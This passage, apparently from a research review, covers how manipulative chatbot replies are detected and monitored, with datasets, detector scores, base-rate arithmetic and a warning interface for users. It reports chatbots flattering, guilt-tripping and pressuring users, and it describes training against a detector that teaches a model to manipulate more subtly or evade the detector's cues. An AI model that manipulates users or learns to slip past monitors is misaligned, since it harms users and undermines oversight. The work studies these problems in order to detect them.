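Because existing detectors had failed to track belief change, Shen and colleagues used four language models to predict it directly. Each model received the conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second.

| Forecast | Correlation with actual change | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
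| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| No change for anyone | – | 15.7 |

The last row follows from the average size of the belief change, which was 15.7 points. Only GPT-4o had a clearly smaller average error than a forecast that nobody would change their mind. The correlations show that the models could partly predict whose beliefs would change more and in which direction, but even the highest correlation accounts for only about 21% of the variation (0.46²).

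Some of that correlation may have come from the first rating instead of the conversation. A participant who starts at 95 can move up by only 5 points but down by 95, so a model could do better than chance just by predicting that extreme ratings will move towards the middle. Adding participants' demographics and personality scores clearly improved the correlation only for DeepSeek-V3.1.

All four models did worst when the assistant was personalised and had a beneficial incentive, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. GPT-4o did best, at 0.54, when the personalised assistant had a harmful incentive. Shen and colleagues suggest that more obvious persuasion makes belief change easier to predict. If so, predictions would be least reliable for subtle influence, which users are also least likely to notice. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

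### Comparing one model under different objectives

Researchers can test how incentives affect a chatbot's replies by asking one model the same question many times, with and without an instruction to discourage cancellations. If a false warning becomes much more common with the instruction, and nothing else differs, the instruction is the cause. They can't run the same test on a newspaper, because nobody can have the same columnist write the same column for a different owner with everything else unchanged.

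Replies vary from one run to the next, so this takes a reasonably large sample. Suppose the false warning appears in 30 of 100 replies with the instruction and 20 of 100 without it. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.06,

so a gap of 10 percentage points could easily be chance. With the same rates in two sets of 1,000 replies, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

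Researchers can compare training rewards in the same way. Williams and colleagues tested their models before and after training on user feedback. They also gave a trained model two descriptions of a user that differed only in character traits, and its replies changed. That change is much better evidence of targeting than any single reply. The GPT-4o rollback allowed a rougher comparison because the two versions differed in several ways.

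Klenk suggests comparing the chosen method of influence with the one that would best reveal reasons to the person, which could also help researchers apply his definition. In the café example, a researcher could instruct the same model to help the user judge whether her plan is sound. If that reply mentions the rent, but the usual reply praises the plan without mentioning it, the information was available to the model and the usual reply left it out. *CogManip* similarly told assistants to respect users' autonomy.

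Comparing replies under the two instructions won't reveal flattery that appears under both. When the replies do differ, someone still has to judge whether the change misleads people, because even an instruction to be brief changes replies. The results also depend on the test questions. Williams and colleagues' benchmarks missed harmful behaviour that appeared in conversations like those used for training.

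Access is another obstacle. Outsiders can usually write their own instructions for a model, but they may not know the operator's. Normally, only the developer of a closed model can retrain it with a different reward. Williams and colleagues could retrain theirs because they used Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download and train.

### When a detector becomes a training signal

A developer with a working detector might also use it in training by discarding the replies it flags or giving them a lower reward. The model can then improve its score by manipulating less, or by manipulating in ways the detector misses. For example, if the detector flags "absolutely brilliant", training could replace that phrase with a calmer compliment that is just as undeserved.

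Suppose 20 of 100 replies contain obvious flattery, 10 contain subtle flattery and 70 are honest. A detector catches 90% of the obvious flattery and 20% of the subtle kind, with no false alarms. Removing the flagged replies leaves two obvious cases, eight subtle ones and the 70 honest replies. Flattery has fallen from 30% to 12.5% of replies, but four-fifths of what remains is subtle. If users reward subtle flattery, further training on their ratings can make it more common again.

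Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

To check whether a model has learned to avoid a detector's cues, a developer can keep a second detector out of training and have people read some of the replies that the training detector passes. If the training detector flags fewer replies but the readers find just as much manipulation, the model is probably avoiding the cues. Jose and colleagues did a similar human check after training Llama not to write propaganda.

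## Detectors built on chatbot conversations

Researchers have also begun to train and test detectors on conversations instead of news. Conversations can supply categories that lists made for news lack, as well as text addressed to one listener. How well these detectors would work on real chats depends on where the conversations come from, and one of the first large collections came from films.

### Dialogue from films and television

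*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang et al., 2024) contains 4,000 two-character dialogues from film scripts. Three students read each dialogue and decided whether one character was manipulating the other for personal benefit. If so, they chose from 11 techniques, such as denial, intimidation and playing the victim. They agreed moderately on whether a dialogue was manipulative (Fleiss' kappa = 0.596).

Most film dialogue contains no manipulation, so the team used key phrases and a classifier to find scenes likely to contain it. About 70% of the final dialogues were manipulative. In the test set of dialogues on which all three students agreed, GPT-4 Turbo, given no examples, was right 66% of the time, while a program that flagged everything would have been right 69% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo often mistook profanity for manipulation, and it wrongly flagged 312 of the 899 non-manipulative dialogues in the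 full set.

RoBERTa reached 77% after fine-tuning on the film dialogues. The team also fine-tuned it on seven existing datasets about the related topics of toxic language and mental health, but none of those versions exceeded 67%. One version, trained to find hate speech in comments on Fox News stories, flagged nothing.

Film dialogue is also an odd model for chatbot conversation, because a screenwriter usually wants the audience to notice the manipulation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used the reality show *Survivor* instead, and had five students label 220 conversations, with a kappa of 0.429. GPT-4o's best F1 at naming the techniques was 0.37. Its reported precision and recall were both lower, so the figures either use different kinds of average or contain an error. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) adds 5,000 dialogues from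 web videos, with the hesitations and interruptions of ordinary speech. All three collections consist of conversations between people rather than with a chatbot.

### ChatbotManip

Contro and colleagues built their dataset from conversations written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B about shopping, personal decisions, past referendums and controversial opinions. In one scenario, an airport assistant tries to sell a family a faster route through security. In each conversation, one model wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns, following a prompt that specified the outcome the assistant should achieve. Most prompts also named one of Noggle's seven tactics. The others named no tactic and required the assistant to be either persuasive or helpful.

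Seven people reviewed 553 conversations after passing a test on the definitions. They rated how strongly they agreed that the assistant was manipulative in general and that it had used each tactic. Krippendorff's alpha for general manipulation was 0.61.

The annotators saw manipulation in about 84% of the conversations with an instruction to manipulate, 75% of those with an instruction only to persuade, and 10% of the helpful ones. Much of the 75% depends on gaslighting, which the annotators saw in 56% of the persuasive conversations. That category is broad, since even a fair argument can make people doubt their own judgment. Agreement on gaslighting was only 0.38, so the annotators may have interpreted it differently.

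Contro and colleagues then tested whether detectors could reproduce the annotators' labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no examples, had the best average F1 over all eight categories, at 0.62. A much smaller model reached 0.61 after training on the dataset. It used BERT to turn each sentence into a vector and a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sequence in both directions, to classify the whole conversation. The F1 scores by category were:

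| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | BERT+BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| General manipulation | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Peer pressure | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Gaslighting | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Negging | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Both models average 0.57 over the seven tactics alone. Gemini's advantage comes entirely from general manipulation, where its precision was 0.87 and its recall was 0.96.

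Both models scored much higher on general manipulation than on most tactics, partly because the general question is easier. A detector that mistakes guilt-tripping for fear enhancement is still right that the assistant was manipulative, but it misses one tactic and wrongly flags another. Gemini found 91% of fear enhancement cases, but only 48% of its flags for that tactic were right. The human labels for tactics are also less consistent, which limits how well any detector can match them.

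The share of positive examples matters as well. About 60% of the entries in the dataset came from prompts to manipulate, 19% from prompts to persuade and 20% from prompts to help. Combining these with the annotators' rates gives

0.60 × 0.84 + 0.19 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.67,

so about 67% of the conversations counted as manipulative. Flagging every conversation would then give an F1 of 0.80. The small model's 0.81 is barely better, while Gemini's 0.91 is a real improvement. For a tactic that occurred in 20% of conversations, flagging everything would score only 0.33, so an F1 of 0.6 would be a better result than it looks.

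In the 2025 version of their paper, Contro and colleagues described the small model as comparable to Gemini. They presented the work again at TrustNLP, a 2026 workshop on trustworthy language processing. In the newer abstract, on Civic and Responsible AI's *AI oversight* page, they report that the large models performed better and conclude that small ones need more work. The scores for general manipulation support the newer wording.

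### False alarms when manipulation is rare

Gemini's precision of 0.87 might not hold in a monitor, because it depends on a test set in which two-thirds of the conversations were manipulative. In 1,000 such conversations, 672 would be manipulative, and at a recall of 0.96 Gemini would flag 645 of them. A precision of 0.87 implies that it would also flag about 96 of the 328 clean ones, or 29%.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1% of real conversations are manipulative and that both rates stay the same. Then the precision would be

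(0.01 × 0.96) / (0.01 × 0.96 + 0.99 × 0.29) ≈ 0.03.

Only about 3% of the flags would be right. Contro and colleagues give a different mix of prompts elsewhere in their paper (80% manipulative, 10% persuasive and 10% helpful). If that mix is correct, Gemini flagged about 45% of the clean conversations, and only about 2% of the flags would be right.

The true figure could also be much better, because many of the clean conversations in the test were unusual. About 144 of the 328 were hard cases, in which the model had been prompted to manipulate or persuade someone but the annotators saw no manipulation. The other 184 were helpful conversations, which most resemble ordinary chats. Gemini's false alarm rate on those could be anywhere from 0%, if all 96 false alarms were among the hard cases, to 52%, if all 96 were among the helpful conversations. A breakdown by prompt would show the actual rate,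 but the published scores don't include one.

The next table keeps the recall at 0.96 and varies the other two quantities:

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Precision if 29% of clean ones are flagged | If 5% are flagged | If 1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 68% | 91% |
| 1% | 3% | 16% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 9% |

A detector for rare manipulation therefore needs a false alarm rate well below 1%, and the dataset is too small to measure such a rate precisely. It has only about 150 entries from helpful prompts, so a detector could flag none of them and still wrongly flag 2% of ordinary conversations.

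Nobody knows the real share of manipulative conversations, but *Who's in Charge?* measures a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 judged that 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. When moderate potential and other problems are included, such as users handing their decisions to the AI, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development. These categories are broader than manipulation, but the variation suggests that a monitor's precision would depend heavily on the subject of the conversation.

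The same base-rate problem applies to the study's own classifier. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is a lenient test. If it wrongly rated just one clean conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% of conversations it rated severe.

### Recommendations nobody asked for

A narrower target may be easier to detect. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) looked for covert selling in 630 conversations that a language model generated. In a third of them the user asks for a product recommendation, in another third the assistant brings up a product unasked, and in the rest the assistant recommends nothing. The simulated users ranged from young children to the elderly. The prompts for just over half of the conversations included one of eleven sales tactics,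 such as flattery or pressure.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one example of each type | 86.4% |
| Small BiLSTM model trained on the dataset | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek R1, no examples | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 65.4% |

Random guessing would give 33% accuracy. Three examples raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points, so it probably already had the ability but had misunderstood the boundaries between the labels. That is easy to fix, and a zero-shot score can understate a general model's ability. Llama reached 78.5% when the prompt included the small model's prediction. This is almost exactly the small model's own accuracy, so Llama may have copied the prediction.

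The scores probably overstate performance in real use, because two annotators checked each conversation against its prompt and corrected or regenerated any that didn't match. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the ambiguous cases a monitor would encounter. Deol and colleagues mention only ten borderline conversations, in which the assistant made a subtle recommendation.

Unlike news detectors, a detector for this task can use whether the person asked for a recommendation. But that alone doesn't show whether the recommendation is manipulative. An assistant that suggests a carbon monoxide alarm to someone asking about a gas heater is being helpful, and one that recommends the worst of three phones may be responding to a direct request. The detector could narrow down which conversations to review, but someone would still have to judge the advice.

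### Training on some conversations and testing on others

Contro and Deol's teams trained and tested their small models on conversations generated from the same prompts. Jiang and colleagues built a harder test in November 2026 using their customer-service assistants. They first asked each model for advice without a hidden goal, then instructed it to promote the option it had not recommended. When a customer short of money asked whether to take a refund or a smaller voucher, the model chose the refund in all 20 trials without the goal, but recommended the voucher when instructed to promote it. This design gives good evidence that the instruction caused the change.

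The dataset has 619,600 replies, but the detectors trained only on replies from nine open-source models with openly stated goals. On balanced tests, fine-tuned DeBERTa distinguished exploitative pushes from other pushes with 79% accuracy when it read only the reply, and 83% when it also read the customer's message. The best general models, given no examples, averaged 62%.

The customer's message mattered most when the same reply could be fair or exploitative. The team replaced the sentence about the customer's situation with its opposite, so that "Money is extremely tight for me right now" became "Money is not an issue for me right now." This changed the correct label for 4,226 replies. A detector that reads only the reply must label both versions the same, so it gets one of each pair wrong. DeBERTa, given both the message and the reply, was right 96% of the time. New training data can therefore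 teach a detector to use the context that news-trained detectors lack.

The detectors also worked well on models left out of training, reaching about 85% accuracy on GPT and Gemini replies. They did worse on new kinds of vulnerability. When they were trained on three of the four kinds (distress, money worries, lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask) and tested on the fourth, AUROC was 73%, compared with 84% when an equally large training set covered all four. Leaving out a family of models lowered the score by only 1.4 points. A company extending such a detector would probably gain more from adding new user situations to the training data than from adding replies by more chatbots.

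Two prompted models, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, created the labels, which makes the 21-point gap between fine-tuned and prompted detectors harder to interpret. The two models examined each reply sentence by sentence, and when they agreed, their labels closely matched those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.89 on replies where the humans also agreed). Prompted models can evidently do this task with detailed instructions. The fine-tuned detectors had thousands of examples of how those two models applied the definition, while the zero-shot detectors were given only a short question.

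Jiang and colleagues also tested detection on a set in which 9.1% of the replies were exploitative pushes. Precision averaged 67% to 69% across all levels of recall, compared with 9.1% for flagging replies at random. This is much better than one would expect from the ChatbotManip scores, though exploitative pushes are probably far rarer than 9.1% in ordinary chats. The detectors also missed exploitation of vulnerable customers more often than exploitation of others, perhaps because comforting replies mention the same worries as exploitative ones.

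### Showing users the tactics

A working detector could be used to warn people during a conversation. Smith and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with an interface called DISARM. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. They based the chatbot on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and adapted it from the one with hidden incentives that Shen and colleagues had used.

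About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small label under each manipulative reply identified the type of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and revealed the specific tactic and the hidden aim. A summary tracked the tactics over the whole conversation.

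| Measure | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the harmful belief (0–100 scale) | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of its advice as biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

People with the interface moved 78% less. This is a large difference of 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 16 points after adjusting for topic. Yet participants confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, and 40.5% of their messages contained no resistance.

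In DISARM, the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan instead of detecting the tactic from the text. Smith and colleagues had first tried using a language model to identify the tactics. On 100 replies, its kappa with two of the researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11, hardly better than chance. The researchers' agreement with each other was also modest, at 0.35 to 0.49. A browser extension monitoring someone else's chatbot would have no access to its plan, so the result shows what nearly perfect labels could do for users.

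The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from the labels. The control group received no warning, and the opening notice alone may have made people more sceptical. No group saw mistaken labels on an honest chatbot. That group matters because a detector with a precision of 3% would attach 97 of every 100 warnings to conversations without manipulation. If warnings reduce trust in honest advice as much as they reduced trust in this experiment, such a detector could do more harm than good.

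### What the new data repairs

The newer datasets fix two of the mismatches with news. They have categories for tactics such as guilt-tripping and negging, and their text addresses one person whose messages the detector can read.

Most of the manipulation in these datasets still comes from models that were instructed to manipulate. By the estimates above, only about 3% of the manipulative conversations in ChatbotManip came from prompts that just asked the assistant to help. A model given a definition of guilt-tripping may produce a textbook case of it, and the same model also writes the part of the user who gives in. The chatbot replies in Jiang and colleagues' study are more realistic in this respect because the models were given a business goal but no named tactic. However, the customers in that study sent a single scripted message and had only two options.

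Making simulated conversations more natural won't necessarily solve this. In *CompanionSim* (2026), participants rated chatbots in simulated conversations as more natural than those in real logs. Most of the difference came from logs that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. A detector trained on smoother conversations may do badly on real ones, which can be strange. Shen and colleagues add that most manipulation benchmarks aren't linked to changes in real people's beliefs or behaviour, so a high score doesn't show that a detector finds the replies that affect users most.

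Some datasets contain manipulation that researchers did not ask the chatbot to produce. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), two raters coded how companion apps replied when a user said goodbye. They found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of replies from five commercial apps (200 replies per app), ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common form was telling users that they were leaving too soon. A sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The raters agreed very closely, with an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app, probably because they were looking for a few specific behaviours at one moment in the conversation.

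### A direct comparison

None of this work includes a news-trained detector, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from the change of domain. Jiang and colleagues come closest by comparing fine-tuned and zero-shot detectors on the same chatbot replies. A more direct test would add a news-trained detector to their comparison and replace the scripted customers with real users.

All three detectors would score the same real replies, and people would label those replies without seeing the scores. The news-trained and chat-trained detectors should start from the same language model and train on equal numbers of examples. Otherwise, a difference in their results could come from the model or the amount of data. The zero-shot detector should receive the annotators' full definition, since a short question put general models at a disadvantage in earlier tests.

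Each detector should also flag the same share of replies, so that none gains by flagging nearly everything. Suppose each one flags the 1% of a million replies that it scores highest, and annotators read 500 random flags from each. The numbers here are invented:

| Detector | Correct flags out of 500 | Precision | Estimated correct flags out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-trained | 5 | 1% | 100 |
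| Zero-shot | 15 | 3% | 300 |
| Chat-trained | 20 | 4% | 400 |

Recall also depends on the total number of manipulative replies, which is unknown but the same for all three detectors, so it cancels out when their recalls are compared. In this example, the chat-trained detector finds four times as many manipulative replies as the news-trained one, however many all three miss. Annotators would read at most 1,500 replies, instead of the 100,000 or so needed to find 100 manipulative ones by random sampling. The estimate would still be rough, because a detector that got 5 flags right in one sample could easily get 2 or 10 in another.

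The labels should also record why a detector failed. If the news-trained detector misses politely worded appeals to fear that the chat-trained one catches, the wording is the likely cause (covariate shift). If it misses flattery, it lacks the category (label gap). Annotators could label some replies twice, once alone and once with the whole conversation. If the context changes their label for a reply, a detector also needs the conversation to classify it.

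Researchers can collect the replies, but users would have to consent to strangers reading their chats. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses nearly 135,000 conversations from real users' ChatGPT histories. Human annotators labelled a sample for several features, including whether a turn involved steering, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 76.8% across the labelling tasks, not far below the 83.8% agreement between the annotators.

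The companion apps' replies to users saying goodbye would make a good pilot test, because they already have human labels and more than a third of them are manipulative. A researcher could run all three kinds of detector on them in an afternoon. A good score would show only that a detector recognises pressure to stay in a conversation, which is much easier to see in the text than a missing fact about water bills.
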